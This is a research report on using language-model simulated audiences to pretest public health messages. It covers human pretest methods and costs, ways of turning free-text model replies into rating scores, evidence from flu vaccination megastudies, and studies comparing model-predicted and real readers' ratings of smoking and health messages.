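# Simulated audiences for pretesting public health messages: evidence, risks and accountability

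## Message pretesting and how a simulated audience is built

Message pretesting means testing a draft message on members of its intended audience before release. Health agencies pretest leaflets, posters, text reminders and broadcast advertisements so that they can fix or drop drafts that readers misunderstand, distrust or resent. Researchers, market-research firms and some public bodies have recently begun to test drafts on simulated audiences as well. A simulated audience is a set of outputs from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Each output is produced as if by a different person, called a simulated respondent, and the set stands in for real respondents. Simulated answers arrive in minutes and cost little, but how far they can replace real readers' answers depends on how the audience is built and what the agency wants to learn.

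### What a pretest is for

According to the US National Cancer Institute's *Making Health Communication Programs Work*, a planning guide with cost figures from 2002, a pretest has to establish whether readers understand the draft, which parts work, whether readers find it relevant to them, and whether anything in it confuses or offends them. In one of the guide's examples, the Food and Drug Administration built a food-safety brochure around the line "Keep hot foods hot, keep cold foods cold," but readers with low literacy did not know what they were supposed to do or which foods counted as hot. In another, readers liked a booklet about AIDS research studies very much, but almost all of them took it as a message of hope and comfort, when its purpose was to get them to consider joining a study. Asking only whether they liked the booklet would not have revealed this problem.

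Offense and credibility are harder to predict without asking the audience. When a chemotherapy booklet for people with limited literacy was pretested, readers found everyday slang for diarrhea offensive and preferred the technical wording, although it was harder to read. In another campaign, to promote exercise, the audience liked the television personality the planners had in mind but did not find her relevant, since she could afford a personal trainer. Planners also use pretests to choose between drafts. The Institute once tested five slogans for cancer research on shoppers in malls and chose "Because Lives Depend on It."

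A pretest should catch failures like the British government's online advertisement of January 2021, which told people to stay home during a Covid-19 lockdown. *Britain withdraws COVID ad criticised for '1950s sexism'* (Smout and Young, 2021) describes a drawing of four households. One woman held a baby next to what seemed to be an ironing board, another taught two children, and two more figures cleaned. The only man sat on a sofa with a woman and a child. After widespread criticism, the government withdrew the advertisement on 28 January, saying that it did not reflect the government's views on women.

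The instruction to stay home was clear, so the poster would have passed a comprehension test. It failed because it also carried a second message that its makers had not noticed. According to PoliticsHome's *Government Has Scrapped A "Stay Home" Poster*, the government would not disclose how the image was approved, so it is not known whether anyone tested it on readers first. The Women's Budget Group, quoted in Oppenheim's (2021) *Government pulls ‘Stay at Home’ advert showing only women doing chores*, objected less to the dated imagery than to officials publishing it "without stopping to think". A pretest may not have been necessary, because guidance from Britain's advertising regulator describes almost the same scene, a man with his feet up while a woman does all the cleaning, as likely to be unacceptable.

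### Human methods, their cost and their speed

Planners have several ways to put a draft in front of people. In a focus group a moderator leads six to ten people through a discussion of one to two hours, which leaves each of them about ten minutes of talking. In-depth interviews take one person at a time and remove the influence of the group. For intercept interviews, staff stop people in a mall or a clinic waiting room, show them the draft and go through a short questionnaire of mostly fixed-choice questions. A theater test hides the advertisement among others in the break of a television program, then asks the audience what they remember. The National Cancer Institute gives these sizes and commercial prices, in 2002 dollars:

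| Method | People needed per audience segment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | At least two groups | $7,800–13,815 for two groups |
| In-depth interviews | About 10 | $5,040–10,430 for ten |
| Intercept interviews | 60–100 | $5,460–14,745 for 100 |
| Theater test | 50–100 | $3,905–22,565 or more for 50, before hall rental |

A "segment" is a part of the audience that planners treat separately, such as men or women, and each segment whose reaction matters adds to the cost of testing. Recruitment for focus groups and interviews starts one to three weeks ahead. According to *Before It Goes Public*, a September 2026 article from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, the full cycle of recruiting, holding sessions, analyzing them and rewriting the draft can take months. Few agencies can do that for every version of every message.

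Online panels are much quicker. Stewart (2026), in *Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence*, tested 83 draft text messages on people with depression who take antidepressants. A commercial panel supplied 181 participants in 131 minutes. Each was paid $3 to complete a ten-minute questionnaire, rating a random half of the messages on how much they would help them remember their medication, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The resulting 7,520 ratings cost about $540 in payments to participants, and the messages' average scores ranged from 2.18 to 3.66. These ratings measure perceived message effectiveness, which is how persuasive or helpful people say a message is. They don't show whether the preferred messages improve adherence, and a trial to test that was still running.

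Only a randomized test measures behavior directly. The agency sends one version to a random group, sends another version (or nothing) to a second group, and counts how many people in each group act. The difference between the groups is the treatment effect. The National Cancer Institute regards such designs as the gold standard for evaluating a campaign but warns that they are often impossible, because mass media leave no unexposed group for comparison. Text messages avoid this problem because the sender controls who receives what, but detecting a small difference takes a large sample. A test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between booking rates of 20 and 22 percent needs about 6,500 recipients per version.

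Finding an objection takes far fewer people than estimating how common it is. If one reader in five would take offense at a poster, ten readers picked at random give an 89 percent chance of including at least one who does. If only one in twenty would, the chance falls to 40 percent, and it takes about sixty readers to raise it to 95 percent. These figures assume that people say what they think, which they may not do in a group. Ten readers are also too few to estimate what share of the public will object. The Institute's guide calls pretesting "indicative, not predictive", and how well human pretests forecast a message's effect is disputed.

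### Building a simulated audience, step by step

Suppose a county health department wants to remind older residents about the flu vaccine. The county, the message and the numbers in this example are invented. The draft message reads: "Flu season has started. Your free flu shot is ready at Elm Street Pharmacy. Walk in any day before 6 pm."

The department first chooses the population, in this case residents aged 65 and over who have not had a flu shot this season. Census tables include age, sex and schooling but not vaccination status, so the department needs health survey data that include it. Without such data, the simulated audience will represent older residents in general, many of whom have already had the shot.

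Next it draws profiles. One way is to pick each trait separately from published percentages, but this loses the links between traits and can produce people who do not exist, such as a 90-year-old in full-time work with three small children. Copying whole records from a survey avoids this. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, took 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each by 31 recorded attributes: country, nine facts about life situation, and 21 answers about personal values. They did not let a model write or fill in any part of a profile, because it would have added its own coherence. Even so, a third of the profiles were labelled "Not applicable" for whether children had ever lived in the household. In the survey this meant that children were living there now, but the prompt did not explain this.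 For the flu reminder, the department draws 300 records of unvaccinated older people, using the survey's weights so that the mix matches the county.

Each record then becomes a persona prompt, the text that tells the model whose answers to imitate. With the message and a question added, one complete prompt might read:

> You are role-playing as a person with these attributes:
>
> - Age: 71
> - Sex: Female
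> - Lives in: A small town
> - Years of education: 12
> - People in household: 1
> - Feeling about household income: Coping
> - General health: Fair
> - Flu vaccine last winter: No
>
> The county health department sends you this text message: "Flu season has started. Your free flu shot is ready at Elm Street Pharmacy. Walk in any day before 6 pm."
>
> In two or three sentences, say how likely you are to go and what, if anything, puts you off.

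Small choices in this text can matter because model outputs shift with the wording of a persona and the order of its parts. Suchecki and Florès always placed the personal values last, directly before the question, and acknowledge that this may have shaped their results. They asked one persona one question per call, with no memory of earlier calls, so that a simulated respondent could not stay consistent merely by copying its previous answers. If the draft is a poster, the model should get the picture itself, because a written description might leave out an important detail. A description of the British poster, for example, might well have left out who was holding the mop.

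The department sends 300 such prompts and collects 300 replies. The reply for the 71-year-old might be, "I'd probably stop by, since the pharmacy is close. I don't like standing in line with people coughing, though." Staff can find objections by reading the replies, but to compare drafts they need a score for each reply and an average over all 300.

Going from 300 simulated respondents to 3,000 narrows the margin of error around the model's average but does not bring that average closer to that of the county's real residents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) put the same questions to the same panel of 30 simulated respondents twenty times per model. Median agreement between runs was 0.87, where 1 means identical answers, and 23 of 31 models reached or passed 0.78, a published figure for real people who answer twice. The paper points out that answering consistently is different from answering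 like a human.

### From free text to scores

Language models do badly when asked directly for a score, as in "How likely are you to go, from 1 to 5?" *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy new personal care products. The study gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same products and the traits of the same people. When asked for a number, the models mostly returned 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, while real people mostly chose 4 and 5. The study interpreted the 3s as a safe middle choice. A single digit also can't express uncertainty. A person who would "probably" go is somewhere between 4 and 5, but a model that has to pick one digit for each of hundreds of similar profiles tends to pick the same one. Instructing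 the models to use the top of the scale more often brought the spread of their ratings closer to the human one, but made them worse at telling good products from bad.

Their remedy is semantic similarity rating. The model answers in its own words, and a separate program compares the answer with five anchor statements, one for each point of the scale, from "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" up to "It's very likely that I'd buy it." The comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike they are. If *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the similarities of an answer to the five anchors, and *s*min is the smallest of them, the probability of score *r* is

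*p*(*r*) = (*s*ᵣ − *s*min) / [(*s*₁ − *s*min) + … + (*s*₅ − *s*min)].

For the flu reminder, the anchors would run from "I definitely won't go" to "I'll definitely go." Suppose the 71-year-old's reply has similarities of 0.71, 0.73, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.79 to the five anchors. Dividing each by their sum would give every score a nearly equal probability, 19 to 21 percent, because almost any two sentences about going to a pharmacy resemble each other. Subtracting the smallest similarity first gives 0, 8, 20, 40 and 32 percent, for an average score of 3.96. The department does this for all 300 replies and adds up the distributions. Maier and colleagues also averaged over six differently worded sets of anchors because the wording somewhat affects the results.

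With this method, the simulated scores came much closer to the human ones. The measure of closeness was one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 1 means a perfect match. GPT-4o rose from 0.26 with direct numbers to 0.88, and Gemini from 0.39 to 0.80. The correlation between simulated and human product averages was about 90 percent of that between two random halves of the human panel. These results are good, but the team, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive, tuned the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys, and all the products were of one kind. The simulated answers reproduced age and income patterns fairly well, but were inconsistent in reproducing those for gender, region and ethnicity.

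Later work found that results depend heavily on how the anchors are worded. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) got 29 percentage points more exact matches from anchors in everyday speech ("Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time") than from formal survey language, although the test sets were small, with 17 and 69 cases. In the same study, a language model that read each text and scored it was right 83 to 87 percent of the time, against about 66 percent for the similarity method. Vera Pichardo still prefers the similarity method because it avoids having a model score model-written text, and because the language model's errors varied only a quarter as much. The second reason is ambiguous, since a more accurate scorer would also make less variable errors.

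The choice of formula also affects the scores. Vera Pichardo rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1, then applies an exponential function that gives the largest more weight. With the setting that worked best in that study, the same reply from the 71-year-old gets 77 percent on score 4 and 20 percent on score 5, compared with 40 and 32 percent under the formula of Maier and colleagues. Part of the spread in a simulated audience's scores therefore comes from the analyst's choice of conversion rule, and only human data can show which rule is right for a given question.

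### Four designs

The audience for the flu reminder uses traits only, which is the cheapest design and needs only a survey file, but traits predict rather little about a person. In the data of Suchecki and Florès, all 31 attributes together explained 19 percent of the variation in people's answers to 15 attitude questions. Measured on the same scale, the attributes produced 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The models gave something close to the typical answer for a profile, and their answers correlated only weakly with those of the actual person (0.26 to 0.28). Running the same prompt again did not help, because the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation that traits leave unexplained among real people.

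A richer design bases each profile on what people have said at length. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built a simulated respondent from each interview. The simulations matched people's answers to a large US social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Echo, a GovTech Singapore tool, uses focus-group transcripts in the same way. For the flu reminder, twenty interviews with unvaccinated residents would supply reasons for not getting the vaccine that are missing from census traits, such as a bad reaction years ago or a pharmacist nobody trusts.

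Digital twins are simulated respondents built from a real person's traits and earlier answers. Toubia and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues also describe, made twins of 2,058 people. In behavioral economics experiments, the twins were 88 percent as accurate at predicting those people's answers as the people were at repeating them. That figure may overstate how well twins capture individual differences. Across 19 digital twin studies that Suchecki and Florès cite, the correlation between twin and person averaged only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because, if 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, twins that always answer yes are right 80 percent of the time without distinguishing one person from another.

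The last design, fine-tuning, changes the model instead of the prompt. Developers continue the model's training on records of how people answered surveys or behaved in experiments. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, is the best-known case. Its developers tested it on participants and whole experiments that they had kept out of the training data. A county health department is unlikely to have enough past responses to vaccine messages to fine-tune its own model, so it would have to rely on one that someone else had tuned for other questions.

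### Three jobs

An agency may use a simulated audience to find objections, rank drafts, or estimate how many people will act. Each use can tolerate a different kind of error, so the evidence later in this report applies differently to each.

Finding objections is the least demanding use of a simulated audience. The 300 replies to the flu reminder might include a remark that "walk in" is an odd phrase to send to people who use wheelchairs, or a question about whether "free" means free without insurance. Staff can judge such remarks on their merits, regardless of their source, and a silly one takes only a minute to read. The serious error is a missed objection, because staff can mistake silence for approval. Hullman and colleagues would call this exploratory use, in which simulation helps to decide what to test on people next. GovTech Singapore likewise treats its personas' reactions as "hypotheses,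 not conclusions".

A model that overrates every draft by the same amount still ranks the best one first. The direct ratings that Maier and colleagues collected bunched around 3 and looked nothing like the human scores, yet they reached about 80 percent of the attainable correlation with the human averages. Conversely, when the team left all personal traits out of the prompts for Gemini, the spread of scores matched the human one better than before, at 0.91, but the correlation fell from 92 percent of the attainable level to 50. Real people had given most of the products nearly the same high marks, so a model could match the overall pattern even if its scores depended little on the product. Evidence from a vendor that simulated scores "look like" human scores therefore doesn't show that they can pick the better draft.

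Estimating how many people will act is the most demanding use of a simulated audience, because a constant error does not cancel out here. An average of 3.96 and the share of replies that score 4 or 5 both measure simulated statements of intention, not vaccinations. Those statements may differ from what real residents would say, and what residents say may differ from what they do. The department also needs a treatment effect, the number of people who get the vaccine only because of the text, which requires knowing how many would get it without the text. Even a good simulation of opinion does not account for the fact that some of the county's residents will delete the message unread, because the prompt shows it to every simulated respondent.

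## How well pretests with real people predict a message's effect

A pretest on real readers is an unreliable standard for judging a simulated audience, though it is the obvious one. When people rate two drafts, the one they call more persuasive often persuades less.

In the central analysis, published in 2018, communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both how persuasive people thought each message was and the attitudes, intentions or behavior that followed. The better-rated message was also more persuasive in 58 percent of the pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rank in ratings and their rank in actual persuasion was −0.05, effectively zero.

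A simple margin of error around the 58 percent runs from about 50 to 66 percent, so the data are consistent with pretests being either useless or modestly useful. The figure also gives near ties and large differences equal weight, so a pretest that fails on near ties but detects large differences would be more useful than 58 percent suggests. Even so, a simulated audience that reproduced human ratings perfectly would repeat their errors, and a high correlation with those ratings is little evidence that it can find the message that works.

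### The dispute over ratings

Many researchers, particularly those who study tobacco campaigns, have more confidence in ratings. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) pooled 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude afterwards. Seth Noar and colleagues later pooled six studies that followed people after they rated anti-smoking messages. Higher ratings went with stronger intentions to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and more quitting (0.20).

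O'Keefe replies that these correlations compare people, whereas an agency choosing between drafts has to compare messages. Suppose two smokers rate poster A and two others rate poster B, and in each pair one smoker already wants to quit. For poster A, the smoker who wants to quit gives a rating of 4.5 out of 5 and an intention to quit of 7 out of 10, and the other gives 2.5 and 3. For poster B, the smoker who wants to quit gives 4.3 and 7.5, and the other gives 2.3 and 3.5. Across the four people, ratings and intentions correlate at 0.98. Yet poster A has the higher average rating and poster B the higher average intention, so an agency that went by the ratings would print the wrong poster. Smokers who already want to quit may like anti-smoking messages more, whether or not the messages influence them.

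One study avoided this problem by using other people's ratings. According to the National Communication Association, more than 1,000 smokers each watched four anti-smoking advertisements drawn at random from a pool of 100. Smokers who happened to see advertisements that others had rated highly ended up more willing to quit. Because the draw was random, a smoker's own readiness to quit can't explain that result. O'Keefe objects that nobody can tell which of the four advertisements had the effect. That is true, but the result still suggests that ratings carry some information about effectiveness across a large and varied pool.

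Noar's group also ran a trial in 2021 in which 1,514 American adolescents watched either vaping-prevention advertisements or neutral videos once a week for three weeks. The adolescents rated the advertisements much higher for discouraging vaping (3.89 against 2.91 out of 5), and a week after the last viewing, those who had seen them were slightly less open to vaping. But the neutral videos were only a narrator reading black text on a white screen, and few agencies need a pretest to choose between that and a professional advertisement. The trial also compared two sets of real advertisements, one about damage to health and one about addiction. Viewers rated the health set clearly higher, but the difference in openness to vaping was small and could easily have been due to chance.

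The wording of the rating question matters too. The adolescents' answers to questions about themselves, such as how much an advertisement discouraged them from vaping, predicted their later openness to vaping better than their opinions of the advertisement did. They gave even the neutral videos 4.03 out of 5 when asked whether the videos were convincing, informative or attention-grabbing.

A pretest can show each reader one draft, chosen at random, and ask what the reader now intends to do rather than what they think of the message. O'Keefe's later review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, drew on 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was much the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. A difference in intentions may therefore identify the better draft even when ratings do not.

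Such a test needs more people than a rating exercise, because drafts usually differ little in persuasiveness. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) cites a review of 206 effects in which the median correlation between a design choice and persuasion was 0.11. The test needs about 320 readers per draft to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

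### The flu megastudies

The best evidence on the effects of vaccine reminders comes from megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once on the same outcome. *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (Milkman, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) tested 19 text messages on 47,306 patients with upcoming doctor's appointments. The texts raised flu vaccination by an average of 5 percent, relative to the rate without them. The most successful one reminded patients twice and told them that a shot was reserved for them. Surprising, casual or interactive texts did worse.

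A larger study ran with Walmart pharmacies in the autumn of 2020. The organizers invited about 100 behavioral scientists to propose messages, and 28 teams designed 22 messages (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). The researchers randomly assigned 689,693 patients to receive one of these messages or none (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022, *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*). One message contained a joke about the flu, another read "More Americans are getting the flu shot than ever," and a third asked patients to text back a commitment.

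According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, 29.4 percent of the patients who got no message had a flu shot at a Walmart pharmacy by the end of December. All 22 messages raised that figure, by 2.0 percentage points on average. The most effective message, which raised it by 2.9 points, was one of the plainest. It was a text saying that it was flu season and that shots were available, followed three days later by "A flu shot is waiting for you at Walmart." The wording may not fully explain the result, since repeated reminders generally did better than single ones. The study also counted only shots given at Walmart, so some of the increase may have come from people who would otherwise have got their shot elsewhere.

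The organizers had asked experts and lay people to forecast the results, and neither group expected this message to win. Even a fairly good forecaster would often fail to pick the winner from 22 messages, and a blind guess would be right less than 5 percent of the time, so this result is weaker evidence against forecasting than it seems.

The forecasts were also wrong about the size of effects. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analyzed predictions by 24 academics, who on average expected a text to add 4.5 vaccinations per 100 people, against an estimated 2.1 in the trial. Their squared error was 64, compared with 4.8 for a rule that predicts no effect for any message. Their shared optimism explains only about 6 of those 64 points, and the rest comes from the scatter of individual forecasts. Because a rule that predicts zero for every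 message cannot help in choosing between them, this comparison concerns estimates of uptake and does not show how well experts rank drafts. In a separate set of trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to messages and forms, even forecasters who had run more than five such trials overestimated the average effect by 2.2 percentage points.

Forecasters were more clearly wrong about a third megastudy. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested eight sets of text reminders for a Covid-19 booster on 3.66 million customers of the pharmacy chain CVS. Both experts and lay people expected the reminders offering a free ride to the pharmacy to work best, but they did no better than the same reminders without the offer. Within 30 days, 5.09 percent of customers who got no text had a booster,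 and the texts added an average of 1.05 percentage points. The best and worst sets differed by only 0.26 points, perhaps partly because all eight told people that a booster was "waiting for you".

### The winner's curse

The top performer in any noisy test tends to look better than it is. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, link this "winner's curse" to auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value the most. In a message test, the highest score usually reflects some luck as well as the quality of the draft.

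Suppose an agency sends each of ten draft texts to 1,000 people. Without a text, 30 percent would get vaccinated, and each draft raises this to 32 percent. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the highest of the ten will be 34.3 percent on average. The agency would announce a gain of 4.3 points, more than twice the real one, for a draft no better than the other nine. With 30,000 people per draft, roughly the size of the groups in the Walmart study, the highest rate would be 32.4 percent on average.

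Statisticians correct for the winner's curse by shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward a common value. In the Walmart study, this lowered the top message's estimated effect from 2.9 to 2.7 points. The other remedy is to test the winning message again on new people. Duckworth and Milkman point to two other studies that support telling patients a vaccine is already theirs.

Ratings have the same problem. The three best of the 83 antidepressant reminders that Stewart tested scored 3.66, 3.60 and 3.59. Each average comes from about 90 people and has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so their order means very little, and a second panel would probably score the top message somewhat lower. The worst message scored 2.18, which is far too low for its gap from the top three to be due to chance.

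### What a pretest is worth

Suppose two drafts differ in effect by *d*, and a pretest picks the better one with probability *p*. Choosing at random gives the agency, on average, the worse draft's effect plus *d*/2. Choosing by pretest gives the worse draft's effect plus *pd*. The expected gain from the pretest is therefore

(*p* − 1/2)*d*.

Realistic values for *d* from the megastudies include the 0.26-point difference between the best and worst CVS texts and the 0.7-point difference between the winning Walmart text, after shrinkage, and the average one. For *p*, O'Keefe's 58 percent can represent an ordinary rating exercise, and 75 percent can represent a pretest much better than ratings have been shown to be.

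| Difference between drafts (*d*) | Extra vaccinations per 100,000 recipients, *p* = 0.58 | Extra vaccinations per 100,000 recipients, *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 points | 21 | 65 |
| 0.7 points | 56 | 175 |

Sending an average Walmart text instead of nothing would add about 2,000 vaccinations per 100,000 recipients, so deciding to send a reminder matters far more than choosing between two competent ones. If a rating exercise cost the $540 that Stewart paid participants, that would be about $26 per extra vaccination for 100,000 recipients in the least favorable case in the table. A county texting 5,000 residents would spend the same $540 to gain a single vaccination, or none if the true value of *p* is 50 percent. A simulated audience could lower the cost of the exercise, but the gain would still be limited by how much the drafts differ in effect.

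The formula assumes that both drafts are fit to send. It leaves out the benefit of stopping a message like the British lockdown poster. The harm from that poster was public anger and had little to do with how many people stayed home.

### What focus groups add

The strongest reason to talk to people is to catch that kind of failure. A rating shows that readers dislike a draft, but a conversation can reveal why, including reasons the planners never thought to ask about. *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students* (2025) describes a pilot in which participants put the draft messages into their own words. One participant took away that students should step in when someone is getting people drunk for sex, which is much more specific than agreeing that a message is clear. The pilot also collected scores, and one of the control messages scored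 slightly higher than one of the nine bystander messages (3.26 against 3.19), but the scores alone don't show a designer what to change.

Meeting people also builds relationships. In the invented county with the flu reminder, a resident might mention that the Elm Street pharmacist once turned her neighbor away for not having an insurance card. She might then offer to announce the free shots at her church once the county fixes this. The county would have learned about a problem and found someone who can spread the message and whom it can call again next winter. But it could also lose her goodwill if it asks for her opinion and ignores it.

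But focus groups are a poor way to measure opinion. Eight people in a room do not give eight independent answers, because a confident early speaker can set the tone and others may go along or keep quiet. Participants may be polite too, especially when the moderator seems to come from the agency that wrote the draft and is paying them. When people keep quiet, objections are also harder to find. If one reader in five takes offense at a poster and all of them would say so, a group of ten has an 89 percent chance of raising the objection. If only half would say so, the chance falls to 65 percent. For an offense felt by one reader in twenty, it falls from 40 percent to 22 percent. Even in individual interviews, people may want to please the interviewer.

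## Simulated and real readers rating the same health messages

Several studies have given models and people the same health messages and compared their answers. This is the closest check on a simulated pretest other than measuring the message's effects. The studies differ in what they count as a match. A simulated audience can agree with real readers on a message's average rating, on which of several messages rate higher, or on each reader's individual rating.

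Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, if real readers give two drafts average ratings of 3.8 and 3.6 out of 5, simulated averages of 3.6 and 3.8 are close to the real ones but put the drafts in the wrong order.

### Smokers and their digital twins

Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*. They tried to predict how individual smokers would rate messages about quitting. The ratings came from an online panel of 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or meant to try within a month. Each smoker rated ten messages drawn at random from a set of 124, giving 3,010 ratings, or about 24 per message. Some messages suggested a distraction from cravings, and others advised noticing a craving without fighting it. The smokers judged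 the content of each message, how much it would help them cope with an urge, and how much it would help them quit or cut down. All three questions measure perceived message effectiveness, not smoking behavior.

The team withheld three of each smoker's ten ratings and had five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, predict them. Zero-shot prompts contained the message and up to 23 of the smoker's traits, such as age, income and cigarettes smoked per day. Few-shot prompts added a few rated examples. The digital twins received the traits plus the other seven messages with the smoker's ratings. For comparison, two statistical models, a logistic regression and a random forest, predicted ratings from traits alone and got 30 to 38 percent exactly right.

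| Question | Best zero- or few-shot prompt, exact rating | Best digital twin, exact rating | Best digital twin, three-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 39% | 49% | 75% |
| Coping with an urge | 34% | 45% | 66% |
| Quitting | 33% | 49% | 70% |

The three-point scale merges the two highest ratings into one category and the two lowest into another, so a prediction of "good" counts as correct when the smoker answered "very good." The 49 percent for quitting came from a twin whose prompt also included the random forest's prediction.

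### Agreement beyond chance

Most of the smokers' ratings were neutral or favorable, so a model could match many of them just by being positive about everything. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of ratings on which the model and the person agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if the model gave the same mix of answers in random order, then

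κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If readers call 80 percent of messages good and the rest poor, a model that calls every message good is right 80 percent of the time, but *p*ₑ is also 80 percent, so its kappa is 0. Suppose a second model also calls 80 percent of the messages good, and agrees with the readers on 76 percent of all messages. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, so this model's kappa is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. The second model is less accurate, but only its ratings help distinguish the messages readers like from the ones they don't.

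The best digital twins had kappas of 0.24 for content, 0.24 for coping and 0.30 for quitting. For content, they matched 49 ratings in 100. Together with the kappa of 0.24, this implies that chance would match about 33, so the twins made a modest gain of about 16 out of a possible 67. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, checked models against people who had reported whether an online argument changed their view. They found kappas of 0.08 to 0.18 and called this "only slight agreement."

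Two things make the twins' result look a little better. Unweighted kappa penalizes a 4 in place of a 5 as much as a 1 in place of a 5. People are also inconsistent. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants repeated about 81 percent of their own choices, though on other kinds of questions.

The figures for the three-point scale deserve more suspicion. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached 69 percent accuracy for content, but its kappa was 0.004. As a digital twin, the same model reached 73 percent with a kappa of 0.11. If a vendor advertises 70 percent accuracy on such a scale, its model may therefore still be unable to distinguish between readers or between messages.

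### What the earlier ratings contributed

The digital twins clearly beat the zero-shot prompts, but they may have done so by learning how each smoker uses the scale, since some people give almost everything a 5. The study did not compare the twins with a simple rule that repeats each smoker's most common earlier rating, and that rule might do quite well.

Ratings of pictures suggest that this matters. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, analyzed how far individual viewers' ratings of photographs and paintings departed from each picture's average. A viewer's habit of rating other pictures high or low explained 18 to 31 percent of this variation. Recorded traits such as age, education and personality explained none of it for new viewers. In the smoking study, the twins were also about as accurate with one earlier rating as with seven. This would make sense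 if they mainly picked up whether a smoker was a generous or strict rater.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the twins' ratings could identify the best messages. They took the 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 messages that the twins rated highest and checked the real smokers' ratings of them. On all three questions, these messages averaged higher than messages picked at random and less than half a point below the messages that the smokers rated highest. That gap probably overstates the twins' shortfall, because the study used the same human ratings to select the smokers' top messages and to score them, which tends to inflate those messages' averages (the winner's curse).

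The advantage over random selection may also be overstated. Only a small, random group of smokers rated each message, and the twins stood in for those same smokers. If a message happened to reach generous raters, both they and their twins would score it highly, even if its wording had no effect on the twins' scores. A stronger test would use the twins' ratings to choose messages and then show those messages to new people.

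Building the twins also required recruiting 301 smokers and collecting their ratings first. The prompts that needed no earlier ratings did about as well as simple statistics. Any savings would come later, when the team could test a 125th message on the twins without going back to the panel. In the invented county with the flu reminder, the department could ask 300 residents to rate seven texts this winter and use their twins to test next winter's drafts.

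This may not save much, since online panels like the one Stewart used are already quick and cheap. A twin also won't reflect changes in the person's views since last winter. The held-out messages came from the same set as the earlier ones, so the study doesn't show how well the twins would work on a different kind of message.

### Reactions to public health posters

In *PHORECAST*, Qadri, Nhu and colleagues (2025) collected reactions from 1,095 American adults to 37 real posters on topics such as vaccination, smoking, nutrition and mental health. Participants first answered questions about their background, personality, sense of control over their lives, and opinions on the health topics. Each then looked at five posters. They used nine-point scales to rate eight emotions, their concern, their motivation to change, how harmful they thought the behavior was, and how open they were to the advice.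 They also wrote down every thought that came to mind.

The team had two small models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Gemma 3, predict the ratings from partial information about each person. It tested each model as released and again after fine-tuning on part of the data, which excluded one poster per topic.

| Predictor | Exact rating | Within two points |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 16.5% | 65.6% |
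| Llama, as released | 16.8% | 60.7% |
| Gemma, as released | 23.9% | 78.3% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 40.1% | 82.2% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 40.0% | 79.6% |

"Within two points" is lenient on a nine-point scale, because a prediction of 5 counts as correct for any answer from 3 to 7. Before fine-tuning, Llama did no better than the random baseline. Fine-tuning greatly raised exact accuracy, but part of that gain could come from learning which answers are common. The comparison lacks a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each question.

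The partial information could also include some of the person's other answers about the same poster. When the fine-tuned Llama received all of these answers, it got 78 percent of ratings exactly right, but an agency that already has them does not need a simulation. With only personality, demographics and sense of control, which an agency could know in advance, exact accuracy was 33.5 percent. Removing the poster lowered this only to 32.7 percent and raised accuracy within two points from 78 to 82 percent. The model was therefore predicting how certain kinds of people answer such questions regardless of the poster, which does not help an agency choose between two posters.

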